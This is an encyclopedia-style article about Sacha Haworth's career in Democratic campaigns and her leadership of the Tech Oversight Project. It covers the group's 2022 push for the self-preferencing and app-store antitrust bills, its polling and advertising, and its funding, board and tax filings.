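# Sacha Haworth and the founding of the Tech Oversight Project

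## Haworth's career in Democratic campaigns before 2022

Sacha Haworth is an American political communications specialist and the executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit advocacy group that launched in Washington in January 2022. The group campaigns against the power of the dominant technology companies, which it calls "Big Tech"; its *About Us* page lists Google, Apple, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Amazon. It first campaigned on antitrust law, which limits how dominant companies may gain or use market power. Haworth previously worked on election campaigns, where she mostly dealt with the press and, by 2020, ran advertising.

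Two published profiles cover Haworth's career before 2022, and both draw on Haworth's own account. The staff biography on the Tech Oversight Project website mentions Capitol Hill, the House Democrats' campaign committee, House Majority PAC and American Bridge 21st Century, with almost no dates. InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center publishes, adds jobs with the politicians Rick Nolan, Jon Ossoff, Kyrsten Sinema and Abdul El-Sayed. InfluenceWatch is hostile to the Tech Oversight Project and calls its child-safety proposals "online censorship", but its list of Haworth's jobs is based largely on the group's own leadership page and a LinkedIn profile. Documents from the time confirm the jobs with Nolan, the campaign committee, Ossoff and Sinema. Haworth's own account is the only source for the jobs with House Majority PAC, El-Sayed and American Bridge, though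 nothing contradicts it.

### Capitol Hill and the House campaigns of 2016

Haworth's earliest recorded job was in the office of Rick Nolan, then a Democratic congressman from Minnesota. She was assistant communications director there until December 2014, according to *Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee*, a staff directory for the 2016 elections. InfluenceWatch appears to list her as Nolan's "senior communications advisor", but it uses that one title for three employers in the same sentence. The directory is better evidence because it dates from much closer to the job.

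Haworth then joined the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party body that works to elect Democrats to the US House of Representatives. The DCCC calls itself the only political committee in the country with that as its principal mission. It recruits candidates, helps them raise money, researches their opponents and pays for advertising. In 2016 it divided much of this work by region. Haworth was press secretary for the Great Lakes and Midwest, and had counterparts for the same region in the political, field and research departments. Researchers generally look for damaging material about an opponent, and the press secretary tries to get it into the news.

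Much of the job was rapid response, which means answering an opponent's claims or a news event within hours to shape the coverage. When the Republicans' equivalent committee promoted Stewart Mills III on its list of contenders for Nolan's seat, the Democrats replied the same day with DCCC's *NRCC Upgrades Stewart Mills III, Despite History of Selling Out Workers*. In it, Haworth invited Republicans to spend more money helping a multimillionaire "lose for a 2nd time". DCCC's *ICYMI* (2016) recirculated a MinnPost article about Minnesota Republicans on the defensive, with a sentence from Haworth at the top. Recirculating an article costs almost nothing, and reporters presumably give another reporter's judgment more weight than a party's.

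Haworth (2016) wrote *The Case Against Jason Lewis* on August 9, 2016, the night Lewis, a former talk-show host, won the Republican primary in Minnesota's 2nd District. Addressing "interested parties", she argued that he would lose to the Democrat Angie Craig. She cited Republicans' own doubts about Lewis, accused him of deleting his broadcast archive from his website, and listed remarks he had made about women, rape and slavery. She also noted that Craig had more than $1.7 million in hand while Lewis had just over $100,000, and that three independent forecasters rated the district a toss-up. She thought Lewis might put off independents and moderate Republicans.

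The prediction failed. Lewis beat Craig that November, although Mills did lose to Nolan again.

Haworth also completed a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown University's McCourt School in 2016, according to the Tech Oversight Project biography. The biography is also the main source for her time at House Majority PAC, but it gives no dates for that work. House Majority PAC is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It exists to elect House Democrats, so it often works on the same contests as the DCCC. House Majority PAC's *New HMP Ad in MN-08 Continues to Expose the Real Stewart Mills* (2016) announced its third advertisement of the year in Nolan's district, on broadcast, cable and digital outlets around Duluth and Minneapolis. The advertisement repeated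 the attack Haworth had been making at the DCCC, that Mills looked after people as rich as himself. Jeb Fain was the spokesman for the announcement, and nothing ties Haworth to the advertisement.

### The Georgia runoff of 2017

By May 2017 Haworth was a spokesperson for Jon Ossoff, a 30-year-old former congressional aide running in a special election for a U.S. House seat in Georgia that Republicans had long held. Ossoff took 48.1% in the first round in April, short of the 50% he needed to win outright, and faced the Republican Karen Handel in a runoff on June 20. *U.S. Republican Vows ‘All Hands on Deck’ in Georgia Congressional Runoff* (2017), a Reuters report published by Fortune, called it the most closely watched congressional race since Donald Trump took office.

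Bluestein (2017) confirms this in *Georgia 6th*, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution report on a television advertisement that Handel launched on May 24. Handel accused Ossoff of misleading voters about his experience and said that he and his allies had been "caught lying" about her. PolitiFact had judged a House Democrats' attack on Handel's office budget "wide of the mark". The Washington Post had called Ossoff's own advertisements misleading, but PolitiFact's Georgia team had found no evidence that he exaggerated his résumé. In the reply that Bluestein printed, Haworth criticized Handel rather than citing the Georgia team's finding, and dismissed the advertisement as "the type of nonsense voters have come to expect from a career politician".

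The quote is a single sentence, and Haworth may well have said more that day, but it shows how rapid response tends to work. A detailed rebuttal would have kept the story on Ossoff's résumé, whereas calling Handel a "career politician" gave reporters a charge against her to report alongside her own. Ossoff lost the runoff but later won a seat in the US Senate.

### Speaking for Kyrsten Sinema

A few months later Haworth was working in Arizona for Kyrsten Sinema, a Democratic congresswoman who announced a run for Republican Jeff Flake's US Senate seat at the end of September 2017. InfluenceWatch lists Haworth as the campaign's communications director. The campaign called her its spokeswoman in its October 2017 announcement of third-quarter fundraising.

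Campaigns must report their finances to the federal authorities, and they routinely publicise a good total early so that donors and journalists take the candidate seriously. Sinema for Arizona's *News* page lists $1,079,438 raised in the quarter and $4,168,354 in the bank. Haworth took the money as a sign that Arizonans were ready for a leader with a record of "working across the aisle to fix what's broken in Washington". That was a generous reading, since Sinema had announced her Senate campaign only days before the quarter ended.

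The strategy is clearer in the rest of the statement, where Haworth gave two examples of what Sinema had delivered: less red tape for small businesses and health care for veterans. Both could appeal to Republican voters. Haworth didn't mention the Democratic Party or Trump, and attacked nobody. A year earlier, Haworth had written page after page attacking Lewis. The jobs explain the difference, since the DCCC memo was meant to make one Republican unacceptable, while Sinema needed some people who usually voted Republican to feel comfortable with a Democrat.

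The campaign kept to this message. In the next quarter's announcement, the campaign manager, Andrew Piatt, repeated Haworth's two examples almost word for word. That same October, Sinema held a round table with business leaders in Tucson, which the campaign promoted by citing her four consecutive awards from the US Chamber of Commerce and two of her bills to ease regulation. Sinema for Arizona's *Press Releases* (2018) date the first digital advertisements to March 20, 2018. One of them showed Sinema's brother, a Marine and police officer, joking with her about how headstrong she was. In *Independent* (Sinema, 2018), an advertisement from July, an announcer praised her "fiercely independent record". Three weeks before the election, the campaign presented a group of 57 registered Republicans who backed her.

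Sinema won a race that Inside Elections had rated a toss-up, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate election in Arizona, 2018*. It is unclear how much the message contributed, since 2018 was a good year for Democrats generally, or how much Haworth did. The October statement shows that she spoke for the campaign at the start, when it was settling on its language, but not who wrote that language or how long she stayed. It is also weak evidence of her own opinions, because she was promoting a candidate who wanted lighter regulation of business, and four years later she was asking Congress for tougher regulation of some very large businesses.

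### Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan

InfluenceWatch also lists Haworth as an adviser to Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official who ran for governor of Michigan in 2018. El-Sayed was well to Sinema's left. He ran as a progressive with Senator Bernie Sanders's endorsement, according to Michigan Public's *Former Michigan health officer Abdul El-Sayed enters Democratic US Senate race* (2025). He came second in the Democratic primary on August 7, 2018. Ballotpedia's *Abdul El-Sayed* reports that he received 30.2% of the vote, behind Gretchen Whitmer, the future governor, with 52.0% and ahead of Shri Thanedar with 17.7%.

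Haworth's work for El-Sayed is the least certain entry in her career. No report from the time seems to connect her with him. When state officials rejected a challenge to his eligibility in May 2018, Michigan Public (2018) quoted Adam Joseph as the campaign's spokesman. Haworth may have advised in the background or worked there at another point before the August primary. If the entry is correct, she worked in the same election cycle for a candidate with awards from the Chamber of Commerce and for one backed by Bernie Sanders, so her employers are not good evidence of which wing of the party she belongs to.

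### American Bridge and the rural Trump voter

During the 2020 presidential election, according to her biography, Haworth ran the paid media programme, which buys advertising, at American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic super PAC. Of her earlier jobs, this was the closest to her later work at the Tech Oversight Project. Newsday notes that American Bridge was known for opposition research, the collection of damaging facts about rival candidates. It had not run a large advertising campaign in a presidential race before.

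The plan became public in March 2019. Bach (2019) reported in *Democratic Super PAC Launches $50 Million Effort to Weaken Trump in 2020* that American Bridge and its affiliated nonprofit hoped to raise their budget from under $30 million to $80 million. They would spend the extra money persuading rural and exurban voters in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania that Trump had hurt their economic interests. American Bridge could do this without a Democratic nominee, and it stayed neutral in the primary.

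Trump had carried each of those states in 2016 by less than one percentage point, which explains the choice of states. The choice of voters reflects the fact that persuading a Trump voter to switch cuts his lead by two votes, while turning out a Democratic supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home cuts it by one. Democrats can gain from converts even in counties they have no hope of winning. But people seldom change sides, so each convert may cost far more than twice as much as each extra supporter who turns out.

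American Bridge called the programme the Swing County Project. A release of June 26 from American Bridge (2020) describes $20 million of television advertising and a new $5 million digital purchase to run through August. The twelve television markets it lists include Erie, Green Bay, Marquette, Traverse City and Pittsburgh, but not Detroit, Philadelphia or Milwaukee, as one would expect of a campaign for small-town votes. Television also reaches people who have already made up their minds, but American Bridge aimed the digital advertisements at likely defectors from Trump and other persuadable voters. The project also used radio and, according to Haworth's biography, mail.

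The advertisements featured people similar to their intended audience. In June, older voters who had backed Trump in 2016 explained why they now supported Joe Biden. In August, the speaker was a special education teacher, also a former Trump voter, who objected to his handling of the coronavirus and the reopening of schools. Presumably, a wavering Trump supporter would accept criticism more easily from someone who had also voted for him than from a Democratic politician. By August, the pandemic had largely replaced the economic argument of 2019.

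As for spending, the summer announcements add up to $25 million, half the sum in the original plan. They contain no final total.

On August 5 American Bridge (2020) announced that Trump's margins among older and white working-class voters had "plummeted" since its advertisements began the previous November, and that Biden was the clear favourite in all three states. Biden went on to win all three. But comparing polls from before and after the advertisements began doesn't show how much they contributed, because the pandemic, the recession and many other groups' advertisements against Trump could also have moved voters. To isolate the effect of its own advertisements, American Bridge would have had to withhold them from a comparable set of voters and look for a difference, and it published no such result with these claims.

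Another anti-Trump programme did run that kind of test. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million social media campaign that lasted eight months and covered 2 million persuadable voters in five battleground states. It found no evidence that the advertisements raised or lowered turnout on average, although the effect varied with each person's modelled likelihood of supporting Trump. The result is a reason not to assume that a big budget moved many votes, but it doesn't settle whether the Swing County Project worked, because that project used television heavily and wanted people to switch sides. Since ballots are secret, an experiment based on public turnout records could miss exactly the change that American Bridge was paying for.

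American Bridge was satisfied enough with the programme to continue it. Newsday reports that the group announced plans to spend $140 million on drawing rural voters away from Trump in the 2024 election, and $50 million on the 2026 midterms. The 2020 announcements name its president, Bradley Beychok, but not Haworth, so the evidence for her part in the programme comes from the biography.

Haworth has not explained the move from elections to technology policy in any known interview or podcast, but used similar methods in both. The Tech Oversight Project describes its work as "research, rapid response, and aggressive media tactics", which would also describe the work of the DCCC's press office in 2016.

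## The launch in January 2022 and the campaign for two antitrust bills

The Tech Oversight Project launched on Tuesday, January 18, 2022, two days before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on the first bill it campaigned for. The Washington Post had described the plan the day before the launch. According to CPI, a competition-law news service that summarised the Post's report, the group intended to use "campaign-style" tactics to push Congress to pass competition laws for the technology industry. Haworth said the aim was to be a "direct counterweight" to organisations that had spent years lobbying for the status quo.

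Two of those organisations were NetChoice, a trade association, and the Connected Commerce Council, which claimed to represent small businesses. Technology companies funded both, and both were running many advertisements against regulation on social media and in email newsletters. The companies also lobbied directly, with Amazon spending about $18 million in 2020 and Facebook a record $20 million. The Tech Oversight Project got most of its money from the Omidyar Network and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project.

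No published account of the launch seems to name a founder or the person who hired Haworth. The Hill's story, excerpted in the Tech Oversight Project's *News & Updates*, credits the launch only to "a collection of critics of Big Tech companies".

Haworth's deputy, Kyle Morse, also came from American Bridge. His official biography lists a 2020 post as deputy communications director of the "Trump War Room", American Bridge's rapid response team against Trump. American Bridge (2019) dated the team's launch to 2017. In *Deputy Communications Director, Trump War Room opening with American Bridge 21st Century*, Van Putten (2019) advertised a job with the same title that involved pitching stories and working with opposition research. Morse was speaking for the super PAC by August 2020 (American Bridge, *RNC Speaker says racially profiling own son is smart*, 2020). The new group needed Morse's experience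 in rapid response as well as Haworth's in advertising.

### What the bills would have changed

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, S. 2992, targeted self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks or treats its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored the bill. Only a handful of companies were big enough to be covered. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the bill would have applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States, and more than $550 billion in annual US sales or market value.

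Suppose a marketplace sells its own phone charger alongside a rival's. The rival's would come first if the site ranked both by price, reviews and past sales, but the marketplace puts its own first. If 300 shoppers a day buy the first charger they see and 100 buy the second, the swap moves 200 sales a day to the marketplace, although its charger is no better or cheaper than before.

Under existing antitrust law, the rival or a government agency would generally have to define a market, prove that the company dominated it and show that the ranking helped the company keep or extend that dominance. For companies above the size thresholds, S. 2992 would have removed the need to prove dominance, so a case could have addressed the ranking directly. The marketplace could still have sold its own chargers, and they could still have ranked first under rules that applied equally to all sellers.

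Enforcers would still have had to show some harm. An article reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *Antitrust’s Big Week in Washington* (2022) said the proposals would ban companies from favouring their own products "in an anticompetitive way", and the 2026 version of the bill covers conduct that would "materially harm competition". Favouring one charger probably wouldn't meet that test, but doing the same across thousands of products might.

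Own-brand goods were a small business even for Amazon, at about 1% of its retail sales. The bill mattered more for services such as Google Maps and Apple Music, which their owners can place in front of users who might otherwise choose a competitor. Luther Lowe of Yelp, a review site that had long fought Google, called the bill "the ball game" because he thought the largest companies stayed large by putting a "hand on the scale".

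The Open App Markets Act, S. 2710, covered app stores. Its sponsors argued in *Blumenthal, Blackburn & Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Legislation*, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, that Apple and Google controlled both the dominant mobile operating systems and their app stores, and so could dictate terms to everyone who sold apps. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Bill Attacks Apple, Google App Store Dominance* (2025) describes one remedy, a right for developers to tell customers about lower prices. A music service that charged $13 a month through the app store and $10 on its website could say so. The bill would also have allowed other payment systems and sideloading, or installing apps from outside the official store.

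### From a New York poll to television

The Judiciary Committee approved S. 2992 by 16 votes to 6 (Fortune, 2022) and then approved the app store bill. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, now had to decide whether to bring the bills to the floor.

The Tech Oversight Project started in Schumer's home state, commissioning a February poll in which 76% of New Yorkers said Big Tech executives had too much influence over government policy. New York Daily News' *New Yorkers show sturdy support for Biden, distrust of big tech* (2022) reported that 12% had a favourable view of Mark Zuckerberg, against 46% for Schumer, who was up for re-election that year. Haworth said she was optimistic that Schumer would bring the bills to the floor quickly. His spokesman made no commitment, replying that Schumer was working on ways to hold big corporations accountable "through legislation or other means".

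Days earlier, the group had given Gizmodo an exclusive on a report called *Whiplash*. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Sold Out on Its Promise of an Open Internet* (2022) described it as a long list of times the companies had backed policy goals they now opposed.

A television advertisement about the war in Ukraine followed in March. The script, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2022), accused some technology companies of still helping Russia to spread disinformation and asked viewers to tell Congress to pass antitrust reform. The connection between the two was weak, since neither bill was about disinformation and some Democratic senators later worried that S. 2992 would make harmful material harder to remove.

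At the end of March, Politico and CNBC reported that several supposed members of the Connected Commerce Council had never heard of it. The reports were useful to the Tech Oversight Project, which wanted to discredit the council. According to the group, Haworth attacked "fake small business coalitions". It recirculated the Politico story at once and again in July, much as the DCCC had recirculated helpful articles in 2016. On April 1 it also issued a mock announcement that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon were buying every railroad in the continental United States.

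The digital rights group Fight for the Future coordinated a lobbying day called "Antitrust Day" on April 4. Common Dreams (2022) counted more than 100 advocacy groups, along with smaller technology companies such as Yelp, Patreon and DuckDuckGo. The Tech Oversight Project sent a truck with a cartoon on its side to Capitol Hill and announced a national programme to contact voters. NetChoice planned to take conservative groups to meet lawmakers the same day.

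By late May, Schumer was expected to schedule a vote early in the summer, and the group turned to Arizona, Georgia, New Hampshire and Nevada, where Democratic senators faced difficult elections in November. It hired Hart Research to survey 1,200 likely voters, 300 in each state. Tech Oversight Project's *Senate Battleground Voters Overwhelmingly Support Antitrust Measures and Reining In Big Tech* (2022) reported that 76% supported S. 2992 and 80% supported the app store bill. After hearing arguments from both sides, between 70% and 72% in each state wanted their senator to vote for the legislation. Haworth said "this couldn't get any simpler" for vulnerable Democrats.

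Television advertisements followed in the same four states. In the first, released on May 31, the Tech Oversight Project (2022) accused the companies of lying to Congress and spying on teenagers, but the script named neither bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2022) announced two more on June 16, with a more direct request. In "Rein In," it told viewers that Zuckerberg and Big Tech were spending millions to stop the Senate, and asked them to call their senators about S. 2992. In "Big Tech Taxes," it argued that the companies charged small businesses unfair fees that raised prices for everyone, a timely argument when inflation was high. Both ran in the four states and Washington, D.C., and digital advertisements also ran in Colorado. Haworth called on Schumer to "make good on his promise" of a vote.

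The opponents spent far more. The Tech Oversight Project (2022) published figures from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, on one campaign against S. 2992. AdImpact put that campaign's spending at $43.8 million across nearly 40 states, starting on May 26. The most went to Georgia ($5.5 million), Washington ($5 million), Nevada ($3.7 million), and Arizona and Colorado ($3 million each). AdImpact put the Tech Oversight Project's own ad purchase at $174,000, rising to $250,000 by the end of June. The opponents' campaign cost about 175 times that June total.

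AdImpact also estimated that advertisements against regulation had made 412 million impressions over the previous year. An impression is one showing to one person, so the same viewer may account for dozens. The Tech Oversight Project gave no comparable figure for its own advertisements, but they brought it news coverage, including in the Washington Post, which may have mattered more than the airtime for a small advertiser. In July Haworth put Big Tech's spending at "over $100 million" but cited no source. AdImpact's lower spending estimate doesn't contradict her, because it covers a single campaign.

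### Polls that pointed in opposite directions

In mid-July, Edison Research surveyed 1,307 likely voters online for the Tech Oversight Project. Nearly 73% leaned towards supporting S. 2992 and more than 74% towards supporting the app store bill, according to an article from The Hill reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Democratic, Republican voters support key antitrust bills* (2022). Support was about as high among Republicans as among Democrats. Haworth said that both bills would pass if the Senate voted on them.

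A week after Edison finished, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New National Poll* (2022) reported that 70% of voters opposed new antitrust regulations for technology companies. Majorities in both parties opposed S. 2992 after hearing a description of it.

Public opinion can't have reversed in a week. Most people had probably never thought about the bill and answered according to how the pollster described it. Neither result is strong evidence of how voters would have treated a senator who supported the bill.

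Other polls were more mixed. Carpenter (2022), in *Big Tech legislation is coming down to the wire*, cited a survey by Pew, which had less at stake, in which 44% of Americans wanted more regulation of technology companies and 53% wanted the same amount or less. He also described a 27-state poll by Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by technology companies, in which very few voters ranked the subject among their top two priorities. Chamber of Progress had an interest in that finding, but it is easy to believe in a year of high inflation and argument over abortion. The results the Tech Oversight Project highlighted measured support for the bills rather than how much people cared about them.

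### Security, privacy and content moderation

The security argument was strongest against the app store bill. Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their stores, so a phone that accepts apps from elsewhere loses a check against malware. Opponents extended the argument to national security. The Chamber of Commerce made that case in a February report, according to Axios' *Two sides gear up for tech antitrust showdown* (2022). Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Launches New Ad Featuring Former National Security Advisor* (2022) announced a seven-figure campaign that accused Congress of helping America's adversaries and featured Keith Kellogg, a retired general who had served in the Trump administration.

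The Tech Oversight Project mostly replied with press coverage and polling. In June it promoted a Bloomberg article under the heading "Sideloading for me, Not For Thee" and declared the national security argument debunked. It also cited the Hart survey, in which 70% of voters sided with the bills' supporters about malware and 60% did so about national security and cybersecurity. The poll results may have reassured nervous senators, but they aren't evidence about the safety of phones.

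How the bills are drafted matters more here. For example, the 2026 version of S. 2992 lets a platform prevent users from changing its default settings when certain security reasons make that necessary. NetChoice's Amy Bos still argues that the companies could face legal challenges over built-in security, pre-installed apps and maps in search results. She has a point about maps, because a platform that puts its own map at the top of the results makes search more convenient for users but is also self-preferencing.

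The privacy concern was that more companies would handle people's data if platforms had to open their features to rivals. The Tech Oversight Project saw the platforms themselves as the danger, and an early statement of its aims called for safeguards to end "surveillance by Big Tech". That was a reasonable complaint, but neither bill was a general privacy law, and weakening Apple's or Google's control wouldn't by itself make other companies more careful with data. The data-access rule in the 2026 version is fairly narrow. Grassley and Klobuchar's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)* describes it as barring platforms from stopping business users from getting or moving their own data.

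Content moderation divided the Democrats. The 2026 version bars platforms from applying their terms of service to businesses in a discriminatory way that would materially harm competition. A company removed from a platform for spreading hate speech might claim that it had been singled out, and the platform might then hesitate to remove the next one. In June 2022 four Democratic senators asked Klobuchar to revise part of S. 2992 because they feared it would limit companies' ability to moderate content. The sponsors dismissed most criticism as the industry's work, and an opinion article that the Tech Oversight Project circulated called such concerns "baseless".

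They had some basis. Such a company would have had to show harm to competition, which is a real obstacle. But when Grassley reintroduced the bill in 2026, he listed "censorship" first among the abuses he wanted to stop, so at least one sponsor hoped it would affect what platforms take down.

### Why the Senate did not vote

In July, negotiations over a separate bill on competition with China broke down, and the Tech Oversight Project urged Schumer to bring both antitrust bills to the floor immediately. Later that month Bloomberg reported that Schumer had told donors S. 2992 was a "high priority" but didn't have the 60 votes it needed. Klobuchar responded that he had promised a vote. On August 4 the Tech Oversight Project praised Schumer after his office told Politico that he did plan to hold one. An allied group bought television time in New York and the four battleground states for the August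 recess (Accountable Tech, *New TV Ads in 5 States Urge Lawmakers to Rein in Prices*, 2022). In September the Tech Oversight Project promoted another favourable poll, from California.

The Congress ended in January 2023 without a floor vote on either bill.

Schumer's explanation is plausible. Democrats held 50 seats, so even a united party needed ten Republicans to reach 60 votes. In committee, every Democrat and five Republicans had voted for S. 2992, though one of those Republicans, Ted Cruz, had voiced concerns. If the four Democrats who wanted changes had voted no, the sponsors would have needed 14 Republicans. The sponsors insisted that they had the votes, but there was no roll call to confirm it.

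Carpenter suggested other reasons: Democrats in close races may have wanted to avoid a controversial vote, and the industry's lobbying may have worried the leadership. He also asked whether Schumer was protecting his family's interests, since one of his children was an Amazon lobbyist and another worked in marketing at Meta, but he offered no evidence that this affected the schedule. NetChoice's *AICOA Falls to Further Irrelevance in the Age of AI* blames the drafting of S. 2992 and says the committee rushed the bill through.

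Voters' lack of strong feeling probably made the other problems worse. Senators had little to fear from ignoring a popular but obscure bill, and if they supported it, they could expect more of the advertising that had already cost $43.8 million. The Tech Oversight Project was trying to change those incentives in four states with $250,000.

### The two bills in 2026

Both bills are back in the Senate under new numbers. Klobuchar's 2023 version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act never got a committee vote. She and Grassley, who now chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced another version, S. 4746, on June 10, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, 2026). It would apply to platforms whose owners have at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and whose monthly US users equal at least 34% of the population over 12.

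The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, welcomed the bill and said the revisions generally improved it. Apple opposes it, as do more than 30 groups that joined the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in a letter to the committee. They object that it covers companies by size without requiring proof of market power, and argue that the cases against Google show that existing law is adequate. Truth on the Market's *AICOA Rises from the Grave Still Looking for a Theory of Harm* (2026) also criticized the bill's return as unwanted.

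The Open App Markets Act was reintroduced a year earlier, on June 24, 2025, as S. 2153 (U.S. Congress, *Open App Markets Act*, 2025). Both bills went to the Judiciary Committee, and neither appears to have had a committee vote since. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

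## Who pays for the group and how it is organised

The Tech Oversight Project is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for nonprofit "social welfare" groups. It can lobby without limit for laws that further its purpose, while a 501(c)(3) charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Unlike donors to a 501(c)(3), its donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) may also take part in election campaigns as long as that isn't its main activity, but the Tech Oversight Project reported no campaign activity in its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

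Each year the group must file a Form 990, a tax return that anyone can read. It covers income, spending, the pay of directors and senior staff, the largest contractors, grants and related organisations. A separate schedule lists donors who give $5,000 or more, but the law lets a 501(c)(4) withhold their names from the public, and since 2020 the IRS hasn't required the names either. Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that supporters of an unpopular cause could face harassment or retaliation. The government now wants more disclosure, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* (2026).

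Some gifts still become public because nonprofits must list their larger grants in their own tax returns. Individuals and ordinary companies don't have to disclose their gifts this way.

### The two founding funders

Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Pam Omidyar set up Omidyar Network in 2004. It has committed more than $1.94 billion since then, according to its *Who We Are*. It consists of a 501(c)(3) foundation and a limited liability company. The foundation is badly suited to paying for a lobbying campaign because US law heavily taxes private foundations' spending on lobbying. The company has no such restriction, and Omidyar Network uses it to fund 501(c)(4) groups and invest in startups. The Omidyars get no charitable deduction for money they give this way.

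Omidyar Network's policy priorities for 2025 included "curbing the outsized power and influence of big tech". The organisation supports antitrust enforcement when monopolies obstruct rivals or stop innovating, and it helps smaller technology companies explain to policymakers how such conduct affects them. It also backs groups that want warning labels on social media.

In 2024, one of the Tech Oversight Project's founding funders led a consortium of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, an AI company, so it isn't hostile to technology companies in general. The project now campaigns for AI legislation, which could affect Anthropic and therefore the funder's investment.

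The other founding funder, Economic Security Project Action, is itself a social welfare group, according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*. It is the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, led when the Tech Oversight Project launched. In a 2019 New York Times essay, Hughes had called for the government to break up Facebook. Much of the Economic Security Project's work is on guaranteed income and cash tax credits, but the charity also commits in its *Form 990* to checking corporate power through "antimonopoly action". The advocacy arm made 12 grants totalling about $980,000 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*.

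One of the Tech Oversight Project's two main backers, Economic Security Project Action, was partly funded by the other, Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network approved $400,000 for Economic Security Project Action on November 28, 2023, and $150,000 for the Tech Oversight Project three days later. There is no evidence that any of the $400,000 went on to the Tech Oversight Project.

### Income and spending

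Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofits' tax data, has the group's returns for its first three years.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,100,580 | $782,299 | $910,105 |
| Expenses | $1,038,579 | $600,960 | $889,146 |
| Surplus | $62,001 | $181,339 | $20,959 |
| Net assets at year end | $62,001 | $243,340 | $264,299 |
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $332,678 | $391,293 | $538,224 |
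| Advertising | $432,517 | none listed | none listed |

Haworth signed the 2024 return in October 2025, and no return for 2025 appears to be public yet.

The group spent the most in its first year, 2022, largely because of advertising and polling for the two antitrust bills. Polling cost $106,500, according to Siviq, and the two items together made up just over half of the year's expenses. Spending fell by $437,619 in 2023, almost exactly what the group had spent on advertising the year before.

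Staff accounted for 32% of the group's spending in 2022 and 61% in 2024. By then it had three employees: Haworth, who earned $206,100, Kyle Morse, who earned $177,274 in pay and benefits, and Marjorie Connolly, the communications director, who earned $116,100. It also spent $226,704 on contractors and consultants, $49,200 on research and polling, and $47,305 on travel, nearly four times what it spent on travel in 2023. From this spending, it seems the group had largely stopped buying airtime and was paying people to do research and deal with reporters and legislators.

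The group is still tiny beside the companies it campaigns against. Facebook spent a record $20 million on lobbying in 2020, about 22 times the group's expenses in 2024. The years differ, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap, and the lobbying figure excludes advertising and payments to trade associations. The Washington Post's story on the group's launch, excerpted in the Tech Oversight Project's *News & Updates*, reported that the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying, advertising, polling and research over a decade.

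### The board and the related organisations

Three directors run the group. Two of them are Haworth and Morse, its two senior employees, who together can outvote the only outsider. Alex Harman held the third seat at the end of 2022, and Dan Geldon held it in 2023 and 2024. The group has no members who elect the board.

This matters most for their own pay. In 2022 and 2024 the group reported that its independent director approved that pay. In 2023, according to Siviq, the group had no independent director and reported no such process. Geldon received $34,132 from a related organisation that year, which is presumably why he didn't count as independent. The group has a conflict-of-interest policy, but no outside accountant audited its accounts in any of the three years, which isn't unusual for such a small organisation.

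The group also owns a company, Safe Tech Strategies LLC, whose stated activity is "advocacy". The company had income of $200,000 in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024. It is a "disregarded entity", meaning that it is treated as part of its owner for tax purposes, so the totals above should include its income. If so, about 44% of the group's 2024 revenue came through the company. The group classed all of its revenue that year as contributions, so this money apparently came from donations rather than client fees. It is unclear who gave it, or why they paid the company instead of the group.

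In 2023 the group gave $30,000 to the No Big Tech Money Project, a separate 501(c)(4) with a Denver address. The group listed the project as a controlled organisation that year, and as related but not controlled in 2024. The project asks candidates to refuse contributions of more than $200 from the political committees, top executives and lobbyists of Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but allows donations from ordinary employees. According to No Big Tech Money's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list of companies comes from the definition of a covered platform in S. 2992, the self-preferencing bill. The project can't monitor every contribution, but it investigates reported violations and gives candidates a week to return the money.

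### "Philanthropic organizations" or "everyday people"

The Tech Oversight Project once said it got "100% of its funding from like-minded philanthropic organizations", and gave Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project Action as examples. It also said it had previously worked with DuckDuckGo and Proton on "public one-off projects". It later described itself as "proudly supported by everyday people" and named no funders.

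The first description doesn't fit DuckDuckGo's records. DuckDuckGo, whose search engine competes with Google, donates every year to groups working on privacy and competition. Its *Advancing Privacy* lists $25,000 for the group in 2022 and $50,000 a year from 2023 to 2025. The earlier entries call it the "Technology Oversight Project", but the description of its work in DuckDuckGo (2022) leaves no real doubt that it is Haworth's group.

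Four donations in four years, worth $175,000 in total, amount to more than a one-off project. The group might reply that the projects were something separate, and that a company's donation programme counts as philanthropy. That would make the statement defensible, but most readers would still conclude from it that no technology company was a regular donor. It is unclear whether Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, gave any money or how much.

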